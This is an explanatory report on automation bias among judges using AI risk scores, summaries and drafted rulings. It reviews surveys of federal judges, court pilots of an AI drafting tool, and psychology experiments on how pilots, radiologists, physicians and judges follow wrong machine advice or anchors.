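# Automation bias and the risk that judges defer to machine-generated recommendations

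## What is automation bias, and what do machines give judges?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and so to repeat its errors. Psychologists described it in the 1990s among pilots, who fly with automated checklists and alarms, and researchers have since found it among radiologists and others whose software recommends an answer. Some judges now receive statistical estimates of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Others use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text and can summarise files, answer legal questions and draft rulings. Courts that permit these tools rely on human review, in which a person must approve, change or reject what the machine proposes. This protects the parties only if the person checks the output, which automation bias makes less likely.

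### Two kinds of error

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission, a division taken from early work on pilots. A commission error means doing what the machine wrongly recommends. Suppose a program rates a defendant as high-risk because it has counted another man's conviction as his. The judge does not open the criminal record in the file, which would reveal the mistake, and the defendant stays in jail. An omission error means missing something because the machine did not flag it. Suppose an AI summary of the evidence in a discrimination case leaves out the page of testimony on which a manager admits his motive. The judge reads the summary, finds no evidence of motive and dismisses the claim.

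Omissions in written legal work are much harder to catch than misstatements. Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence* that a reader can check a false citation or a misquoted source against a legal database, but nothing in the draft shows that a controlling case is missing. To find it, the reader has to redo the work that the tool was meant to save, and Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot catch such errors even in principle. This is slightly overstated for courts, since the losing side's brief will often name the authority that a summary leaves out, though that helps only if the judge reads the brief.

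Jovchevski and colleagues add the condition that evidence against the machine's answer must have been available. On their definition, a judge who followed a wrong risk score was unlucky rather than biased if nothing in the file contradicted it. They also separate a weak form of the bias, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which she looks at it and follows the machine anyway. A judge who signs an order without opening the transcript shows the weak form. One who reads the transcript, notices that it contradicts the AI summary and still follows the summary shows the strong form. They would also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, which is more debatable. This exclusion may be fair to the decision-maker, but it makes no difference to the party who loses, and it would excuse many overworked courts.

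### Counting the harm

Over-reliance, a narrower term than automation bias, means following wrong advice in cases the person would have got right alone. A judge over-relies if she would have worked out a filing deadline correctly but adopts the wrong date from an AI memo and dismisses the claim as late. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a judge reads two cases cited in the memo, keeps the one that supports the point, and strikes the one that doesn't. Williams notes that this can be measured by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

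People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, in which they reject machine advice that is better than their own judgment. A judge who has seen a tool make a bad mistake may later ignore a risk score that predicts missed court dates better than she does.

We can tell that someone over-relied on advice only if we know what she would have decided alone. Suppose, for example, that a reviewer decides 100 cases, each with two possible answers. Alone she would get 80 right, and the machine gets 90 right. The machine's advice is wrong in 10 cases. She would have got 8 of those right alone, but she follows the machine in 4 of the 8. The advice is right in the other 90 cases. She would have got 18 of those wrong alone, and the advice corrects 12 of them. Suppose also that she never abandons a right answer when the advice is also right, and that she keeps any mistake that the machine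 shares.

| Machine's advice | Reviewer alone | Cases | Right after advice | Wrong after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Right | Right | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 80 right | 100 | 88 | 12 |

The judge's accuracy rises from 80 to 88. Wrong advice contradicted her correct answer in only 8 cases, and she followed it in 4, so her over-reliance rate is 4 in 8. Twelve parties get a correct decision because of the machine, but four others lose one they would have had without it. A court that looked only at the total would correctly see an improvement, but it would miss those four losses.

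Without the column for the reviewer alone, we would overcount the harm done by the machine's advice. She ends with the machine's wrong answer in 6 of the 10 bad-advice cases, but she would have reached it by herself in 2 of those, so the advice did harm in 4. Counting overrides (decisions that depart from the machine's recommendation) is also a poor test of vigilance, because she is wrong in 6 of her 10 overrides. We cannot tell from the totals whether those 6 come from algorithm aversion or honest disagreement, or whether she shows selective adherence, which means following the machine mainly when it fits what she already believes.

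The reviewer in this example would score higher still if she always followed the machine. She would be right in 90 cases, with an over-reliance rate of 8 in 8. With perfectly appropriate reliance, she would accept all 90 pieces of correct advice and keep her own 8 correct answers, for a score of 98, though nobody should expect that from a real person. Someone who objects to deference when the machine is more accurate than the reviewer therefore needs either a realistic way for her to score above 90 or a reason that does not depend on accuracy, such as a party's claim to a decision by a judge.

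Researchers have two main ways to find out what people would have decided alone. They can ask for a decision, then show the advice and ask again. This reveals each change of mind, but people who have already committed to an answer may defend it harder than a judge who sees the advice at the start. Researchers can also randomly assign people to work with or without advice and compare the groups. This gives the average effect but doesn't show who changed their mind. An ordinary court file allows neither method, because it records only what the judge ordered after seeing the advice.

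### What judges receive

Some of the machine-generated advice judges get recommends a specific action, and some only supports analysis. Drawing on 2010 work by Parasuraman and Manzey, Jovchevski and colleagues note that automation bias tends to be stronger with the first kind.

A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. The judge sees a number or a band such as "high", and in some places also a recommendation to release or detain. Other systems break a legal rule into its requirements and recommend an answer on each, such as that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the claim came in time. The judge can then disagree with one answer without discarding the rest, but has more recommendations to check.

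Judges also use AI for tasks that look more modest, such as summaries and chronologies. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, feeds the filings in a case into an AI tool and gets back a timeline and a list of the parties' claims, which would take his clerks up to an hour to produce. He may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer, or have it search the evidence in an age discrimination case for statements that look discriminatory. The tool doesn't recommend a decision in any of these tasks, but it can leave out something that matters. If its search misses a statement, the judge may never see it.

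Research answers and memos bear more directly on the ruling. Samantha Jessner, a judge in Los Angeles, told Wu that she asks a tool which authorities control a question of California law. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, using AI during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, which leaves little time for checking. *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that India's government is pilot-testing a legal research assistant for judges.

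The AI draft comes closest of all. It is a ruling, order or part of one that an LLM writes for a judge to review. It can contain hallucinated citations, which are references to cases, statutes or quotations that the LLM has invented, and a few of these have already appeared in issued rulings. The three judges Wu interviewed about drafting all said they decide before they ask for the draft, though we have only their own account of this. If they keep to that order, the draft cannot affect who wins, but it can still introduce wrong facts or bad authority into the reasons.

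### How many federal judges use AI

The best figures come from a survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. From a list of 1,738 active federal judges, they drew 502 at random, about 29 per cent each of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. They emailed the questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3 per cent) replied. Linna says in Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026) that, as far as the team knows, no earlier study of federal judges' AI use had a random sample. Rodriguez, the Texas judge with the AI timelines, co-wrote the survey.

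The legal technology site LawNext reports that 61.6 per cent of respondents had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but 22.4 per cent used one daily or weekly. Bankruptcy judges were the most frequent users; 32.2 per cent used one daily or weekly, compared with 13.9 per cent of district judges, though these groups are small. Respondents used Westlaw's AI research tools most, followed by ChatGPT.

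Some of the 61.6 per cent who reported using an AI tool seem to have used it so little that they do not count themselves as users. When the survey went on to ask about tasks, 51 per cent chose "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had just reported using a tool. The headline figure's margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, but this accounts only for chance in sampling, not for any bias caused by the 390 judges who never answered. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, or users may have preferred not to disclose their use. Jaitley and colleagues say they cannot tell.

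For automation bias, the tasks judges use AI for matter more than the total number who use it. Legal research was the most common use, at 30 per cent, followed by document review at 15.5 per cent. Only 1.8 per cent, or two of the 110 judges who answered, used AI to draft case documents such as orders and opinions, and the same share said they used it to "make decisions". Another 4.5 per cent used it to "inform decisions". So at the end of 2025, federal judges used AI mostly for research and summaries, and very few reported asking it for drafts.

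Judges reported that in 39.8 per cent of chambers someone other than the judge used AI for research, and several wrote that they could not say what their staff did. A judge can therefore read AI-generated research in a clerk's memo without knowing it. About a third of the judges permitted AI in chambers, 20.4 per cent formally prohibited it and 24.1 per cent had no official policy. Nearly half said that court administrators had offered them no training.

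These findings measure use rather than over-reliance, since a judge may use a tool every day and still check everything it produces. One respondent did describe over-reliance, as the worry that "I'll gloss over some nuance that I would have caught" when doing the work alone. The judge had the same worry about human staff and thought AI multiplied the risk. Another judge, with between 3,500 and 5,500 cases open at a time, did not expect to spot invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless opposing counsel raised them.

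### The Learned Hand pilots

The survey left out state judges, who make up most of the American bench, and state courts have gone furthest in running organised pilots of AI drafting. Learned Hand, a company that the former law clerk Shlomo Klapper founded in 2024, sells judges an AI tool that runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Michigan's Supreme Court has used it since the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026).

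The Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, began its pilot in February 2026. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that the contract is worth roughly $314,000 and that six civil judges and their research attorneys are using the tool. A judge uploads the papers in a case, and the tool organises the record, does research and analysis, drafts, and verifies citations. The form of its output depends on the type of motion. Learned Hand stresses in its announcement that every output links back to the case file. These links make commission errors quicker to catch, but they don't help judges notice a fact or an argument that the tool left out.

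The drafts include tentative rulings, which are provisional decisions that a judge prepares before the hearing. Court officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it. One Los Angeles judge outside the pilot doubted that this would be enough, because even a draft one rejects "has become your reference point". Psychologists call this anchoring, the influence of a first number or answer on a later judgment. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, shared the concern but said that a law clerk's tentative view has the same influence on a judge who has not yet formed one. If he is right, when the judge sees a draft matters at least as much as who or what wrote it. A tentative ruling that arrives before the judge has read the papers reverses the order that Rodriguez and Jessner describe.

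It is unclear whether such a draft has yet determined the outcome of any litigant's case. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the court is testing the tool on motions that judges have already decided, not on live cases. The contract allows use in live cases and also covers two kinds of criminal motion, to suppress evidence and for relief after conviction, although the court says it is not currently using the tool for criminal matters. Riverside County has a smaller, $10,000 pilot in which seven attorneys who assist civil and probate judges use the tool, mainly for research memos. The court says they do not draft tentative rulings with it. Because the attorneys handle the tool's output before it reaches a judge, there is a second chance to catch errors, but the attorney and the judge may each assume that the other has checked.

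Learned Hand says that it tests for accuracy and bias, but by May 2026 it had published no results. The Los Angeles court says it holds the tool to the standard of a law clerk, which means accurate research, sound analysis and reliable work. That standard tests only the machine. In the 100-case example, such a test would yield the figure of 90 but no information about the four parties. If the court does use decided motions, it already has rulings that judges reached without the tool. It could give the same motions to other judges together with drafts, some of them wrong, and count how often they reach a wrong outcome where the original judge reached a correct one. The officials who spoke to CalMatters described no such comparison.

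## How often do people follow machine advice that is wrong?

Since the 1990s, psychologists have compared the decisions people make with and without a machine's advice. In the best-known experiment, students followed a computer's false prompts about two times in three. Later studies of radiologists and physicians also found that wrong advice seriously harmed their judgments, but several studies of officials and lay people found that they trust a machine no more than a human adviser. These results can't be compared directly, because some researchers compared people who got wrong advice with people who got none, while others compared them with people who got correct advice or who got the same advice from a person.

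### Students and pilots in flight simulators

The experiment on students comes from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Half of the eighty undergraduates had a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The students steered a symbol with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. The aid announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

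Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same six. The students with the aid also carried out 65 per cent of the false instructions, although the correct reading was on their screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On average, they underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it caught 81 per cent of events when it caught 94 per cent.

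According to the abstract of the 1999 article, the students without the aid outperformed those who had it. They did so on the events the aid got wrong, but they did worse overall in Skitka's totals for the NASA report. The second row below is the total minus the first row.

| Events | Number | Average right with aid | Average right without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
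| Aid silent or wrong | 12 | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. The second figure may be a little overstated, because Skitka counted any button press on the unannounced events as a success, even the wrong button, and students without the aid got only 82 per cent of the ordinary events right under stricter marking. Still, students without the aid had almost no trouble with the twelve events on which it failed, so nearly all of the errors that students with the aid made there count as over-reliance in the strict sense.

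Skitka then ran a similar task with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. They missed 31 per cent of unannounced events and obeyed 54 per cent of false instructions, and having a partner did not significantly change either rate. This is discouraging for courts that rely on both an attorney and a judge to check the same output. However, the partners were also doing multiplication problems during the flight, so they were not checking full-time.

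Trained pilots did no better in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false message that an engine was on fire. The pilots could have checked the message against five other indicators, and the researchers had reminded them of this beforehand. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, though they said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. That study had no comparison group without the display. In a separate study, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots using paper checklists.

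Ethical Psychology (2026) summarises a 2012 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, which covered 74 studies from health care, aviation and human-computer interaction. They pooled trials of clinical software and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent in relative terms. A clinician who would make 20 mistakes in 100 cases without advice would make about 25 with wrong advice. By the same measure, the students' missed events rose more than thirteenfold, mainly because they missed almost none without the aid. A multiplier from an easy task is therefore a very poor guide to a hard one, where people make plenty of mistakes on their own.

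### Radiologists and wrong ratings

Radiologists are a better comparison for judges than students are, since they interpret ambiguous material and have years of training. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI system had produced these ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

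The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

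The experiment can't quite show how much of the drop in accuracy was caused by wrong advice, though people often read the figures that way. Every radiologist had a suggestion for every image, so nobody knows how they would have rated the same twelve mammograms alone. If those images were harder than the rest, their difficulty caused some of the drop. The right-advice figures are also too high to serve as a baseline for unaided accuracy, since some of those readers would have made mistakes without help.

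Experienced readers' better results are similarly hard to interpret, because a veteran would probably do better on a difficult image with or without advice. There is more direct evidence that novices deferred more. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that when the supposed AI wrongly suggested a more suspicious category, inexperienced readers scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced. The inexperienced readers were also less confident in their own ratings.

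*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a smaller eye-tracking experiment that did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent alone to 39 per cent with the AI, which means they made more omission errors. Ten readers is a very small sample, though, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

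Outside the laboratory, people seem to accept wrong machine readings less often. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent of cases the mistake led to unnecessary drugs. The tracings came from real patients, and a doctor who doubts a tracing can read it again or examine the patient.

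Patients may still be better off with the software. Sánchez also reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening.

### Physicians and chatbots

An AI memo gives a judge fluent prose, unlike a warning light or a numerical rating. The closest medical test of advice in this form is a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ChatGPT-4o's recommendations available alongside ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations.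 For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants chose to consult the chatbot. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct 90.5 per cent of the time with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

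These averages appear to cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, the drop there was about twice the average. But the study had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice, which the second group lost in half its cases, rather than harm from bad advice. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis anyway would score lower than a colleague whom ChatGPT had corrected, even if the flawed recommendation never influenced her.

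The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. It does show that physicians still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation. Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and still rated the evidence on trained physicians as a "signal", because it rested on this one trial. The findings on wrong mammogram ratings and missed cancers got the same rating for the same reason.

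A different trial in Sánchez's review found almost the opposite problem. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians a set of complex written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, an earlier LLM. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians would have done far better if they had adopted all its answers. The trial did not establish why they didn't, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

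### People who resist the machine

Goh's result adds to a long line of research on people rejecting good advice from machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to be paid according to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75 per cent of studies find such aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

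Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made estimates, received advice and could then revise their estimates. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. Professional forecasters were an exception. They gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

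The two findings can be reconciled. Dietvorst's participants turned away from the model after seeing it fail, whereas Logg's usually received advice with no record of failure. A judge could be in either position, having caught the tool in a mistake or used it for months without noticing the mistakes it made.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) is the most direct challenge to automation bias among public officials. It reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants. People read a negative prediction about a schoolteacher's performance, along with conflicting evidence, and made an employment decision. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, with 605 members of the public, those who saw the algorithm's prediction were no more likely to follow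 it than those who saw the expert's. The second study, with 904 people, found the same.

The second study also tested selective adherence. Participants followed a negative prediction more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human. The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They also deferred no more to the algorithm than to a human, but they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect this was because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was fresh in the civil servants' minds. In that scandal, the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and the public.

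If automation bias means trusting a machine more than a person, these studies are good evidence that it is not universal. If the term means accepting an output without checking it, the studies leave the question open, because people may fail to check human and machine advice equally often. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians to a similar degree whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. This supports the Los Angeles district attorney's comparison of AI drafts with law clerks' views. If he is right, replacing a clerk's memo with an AI memo would not necessarily make a judge more deferential, but it would still be worse if the AI made more mistakes or mistakes that are harder to spot.

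Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined the combined result of both tendencies in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combinations tended to fall short of that standard on tasks that involved making a decision. They exceeded it when the people were better than the AI, but fell short when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which Medical Economics also cites, found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

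The reviewer in the earlier 100-case example fits this pattern. Over-reliance and algorithm aversion can both make a team perform worse than its best member, so the courts can't assume that a human reviewer will catch a good system's errors without also rejecting some of its correct answers.

### Police, lawyers and lay judges

Two groups of researchers have studied these questions in contexts closer to the courtroom. In autumn 2022, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law for *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (2025). Lawyers and law students made up 42 per cent of the sample and judges only 2.8 per cent, or about 29 people.

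In the first experiment, respondents read short profiles of real defendants from Florida and estimated the chance that each would commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. Kennedy and colleagues showed everyone the same second estimate but randomly attributed it to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like the respondents. They calculated the weight each respondent gave this advice by dividing the change in her estimate by the gap between her first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 40 per cent, sees advice of 60 and moves to 45 has moved 5 points out of a possible 20, a weight of 0.25.

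Most respondents stuck fairly close to their own view, and 79 per cent gave the advice a weight below one half. Respondents gave the algorithm about 6 per cent more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12 per cent more than the survey. The preference for the algorithm over the judge is not very robust. When Kennedy and colleagues instead measured how far the final estimates lay from the advice, the algorithm and the judge differed by about one point, which could have been due to chance.

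Many respondents' opinions of algorithms did not match how they used the advice. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed every estimate to match the algorithm's. Others praised algorithms but ignored the advice. A judge's stated scepticism about AI is therefore weak evidence of how she will treat its output.

Respondents did not show the same preference for the algorithm in the other two experiments. In one, they were about 5 percentage points more willing to issue a search warrant on a facial recognition match than on an anonymous tip, but an eyewitness identification had the same effect. Kennedy and colleagues claim in their introduction that facial recognition had a larger effect than the eyewitness, but their results contradict this. In the other, respondents sentenced a drug defendant after reading a recommendation of two years, well below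 the guideline range of 5 to 15 years. They stayed closest to the recommendation when it came from a probation officer or a prosecutor. They gave an algorithm's recommendation about as much weight as a judge's, and less than a probation officer's.

None of these experiments measured over-reliance, because none included advice that was known to be wrong. A respondent who moves towards an algorithm's estimate may be improving her forecast. The sample also had too few judges for Kennedy and colleagues to analyse separately. They did compare other professions and found no significant differences, which is weak evidence that judges are not a special case.

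*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two online experiments with ordinary citizens in Japan, where lay judges sit with professional judges and help decide both verdict and sentence. Participants read about a killing within a family and chose a sentence on an eight-point scale from a suspended sentence to prison. A judge and an AI had given opposite recommendations, and the researchers varied which one recommended prison.

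Contrary to what Watamura and colleagues expected, people did not side with the judge when the case called for sympathy, as with a woman who killed a violent husband. Sentences were much lighter in the sympathetic cases, averaging 3.43 against 5.20 in the first experiment, but who had recommended what made no significant difference. The second experiment, about a man who killed his mother, gave the same result.

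Watamura and colleagues conclude that participants deferred equally to the judge and the AI, but the data are equally consistent with participants ignoring both. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because the two recommendations always conflicted and no group decided without them. Both samples also shrank by more than half. In the first experiment, 948 of 1,735 people failed at least one of three questions about details of the case, which left 787 for the main analysis. The second sample fell from 1,731 to 860. At most, the experiments suggest that people who see conflicting opinions from a judge and an AI do not automatically prefer either one.

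### Why no single rate fits judges

The students' 65 per cent and the electrocardiogram study's quarter are hard to apply to courts, partly because the machines in these experiments failed at very different rates. Skitka's aid mishandled 12 events in 100, Dratsch's supposed AI was wrong on 12 of 40 test images, and Qazi's flawed recommendations were wrong in half the cases. If a judge adopts 65 per cent of a tool's errors, she will make about 20 bad decisions in 100 cases because of a tool that is wrong in 30 of them, but only about one if the tool is wrong in 2.

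Her acceptance rate would probably not stay at 65 per cent either. Frequent errors could put her on guard, as they did Dietvorst's participants, while rare ones might give her little reason to keep checking. Sánchez points out that the error rate in Dratsch's experiment was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. This makes the total harm in the experiment unrealistically large, but we can't tell from it whether readers using a better system would catch a larger or smaller share of its errors.

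The effort needed to check advice also varies. Students could have exposed a false instruction by glancing at a gauge, though many didn't, while radiologists had only the image and their own judgment. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something the user can inspect quickly, and less when checking its conclusion takes as much thought as reaching one independently, though he notes that nobody has tested this directly. In judicial work, looking up a citation takes a minute, but checking an AI memo's assessment of a line of authorities may take as long as writing the memo. The same judge could rarely over-rely on AI for citations but often do so for legal analysis.

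Expertise does not reliably prevent people from misjudging machine advice. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong ratings better than the novices, which is encouraging for judges with long service. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not cure it. Logg's professionals made the opposite mistake and discounted good advice. A judge's expertise also varies from case to case. A judge with twenty years of experience in criminal trials may be close to a novice in a patent dispute.

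Working conditions also differ, which could raise or lower the rate. The students had seconds to respond and nothing at stake. A judge usually has days, has to give reasons, and hears from lawyers who are paid to find mistakes. But she may also have thousands of open cases, including some in which a party has no lawyer and can't spot a bad authority. The order of events matters too. Agudo and colleagues found that people judged more accurately when they formed their own view before seeing an AI's wrong answer. Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggested rating from the start, as some judges would see a draft ruling.

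## Why do careful reviewers accept wrong advice?

The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message knew how to check the message but didn't. Psychologists attribute such lapses to limited attention, trust in a machine that has worked well, anchoring, and the presence of other people who could have caught the mistake. Limited attention and anchoring have the most evidence. A simpler reason is that checking takes time and usually finds nothing, so even a reviewer with none of these weaknesses would check less as the machine got better.

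### Attention and trust

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey brought together research on automation bias and on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026), they concluded that both problems come from how people divide their attention, and that people are most likely to skip independent checks when mentally overloaded.

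A judge preparing for a full day of hearings is in a similar position. The AI chronology looks finished, so she works on the ruling she still has to write. This explains the weak form of automation bias, in which the reviewer never opens the transcript. It is a poorer explanation of the strong form, in which the reviewer reads the transcript and still accepts the chronology, unless she is too distracted to take in the contradiction between them. Parasuraman and Manzey also drew on research in aviation, medicine and the military, where people often have less time to check than a judge does.

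Trust in a machine grows with each correct output. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a long run of correct operation, which a judge would face when a tool that had worked for months first failed. They link automation bias to first failures in which the machine gives wrong advice, and complacency to those in which it gives no advice. But people can defer to a machine without trusting it too much. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed most of its false instructions.

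A tool's clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Suppose a tool is wrong in one of every 20 outputs on average, and a judge checks every output but finds only half of the errors. After 20 outputs, there is a 60 per cent chance that she has found no errors. If she then stops checking, she will learn of errors only when somebody complains, and her confidence may keep growing with each output she hasn't checked.

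### Judges and anchors

Anchoring is the only one of these mechanisms that researchers have tested repeatedly on judges. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) recounts the classic demonstration, in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then asked for an estimate. People who saw 10 guessed 25 per cent, and people who saw 65 guessed 45 per cent.

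Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges. The judges had to set damages for someone badly injured by a delivery truck, whose owner had admitted liability. Half of them first ruled on a frivolous motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court, and nearly all of them denied it. Although they had rejected the $75,000 figure, it lowered their awards by 29 per cent, to an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 from judges who never saw the motion.

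*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes several later experiments with similar results. Judges awarded less when they learned that the plaintiff had been willing to settle for $175,000, and more when they learned that she wouldn't take less than $10 million, although the materials reminded them that they must not use settlement talks in this way. In another experiment, administrative law judges set damages for a worker whose supervisor had racially abused her and fired her when she complained. She testified that she had seen a similar case on a court TV show. The judges awarded a median of $6,250 when she gave no figure, and $50,000 when she said the plaintiff on the show had won $415,300.

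German researchers Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) found, in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, that legal professionals moved towards a sentencing demand even when they knew it was random. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes two of the experiments. In one, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for three or nine months on probation and were told clearly that the number was random. Those who saw the higher number gave longer sentences. In the next, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by rolling dice that the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. Those who rolled the higher number also gave longer sentences, though 79 per cent of the lawyers said the number was irrelevant to their decision.

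The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* reports that a high demand from the prosecutor increased sentences by 28, 50 and 60 per cent in three studies. These figures are second-hand, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

Experienced judges in the German studies were as biased as junior lawyers but felt much more certain of their answers. Englich also reports that defence lawyers moved their own recommendations towards the prosecutor's demand without seeming to realise it. This is a bad sign for courts that rely on the losing side to correct a tool's errors, since that side's lawyers may have read the same output.

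These anchors were motions, settlement offers, testimony, lawyers' demands and dice, not AI outputs, so we can only infer that a risk score or an AI draft would have the same effect. Rachlinski and colleagues concede that every anchor in the earlier studies of judges except the dice arguably gave the judge some information. For example, a plaintiff's willingness to settle for $175,000 is some evidence of what her claim is worth, even if the law forbids a judge to use it. They also suspect that the dice were so strange that some participants did not take the study seriously.

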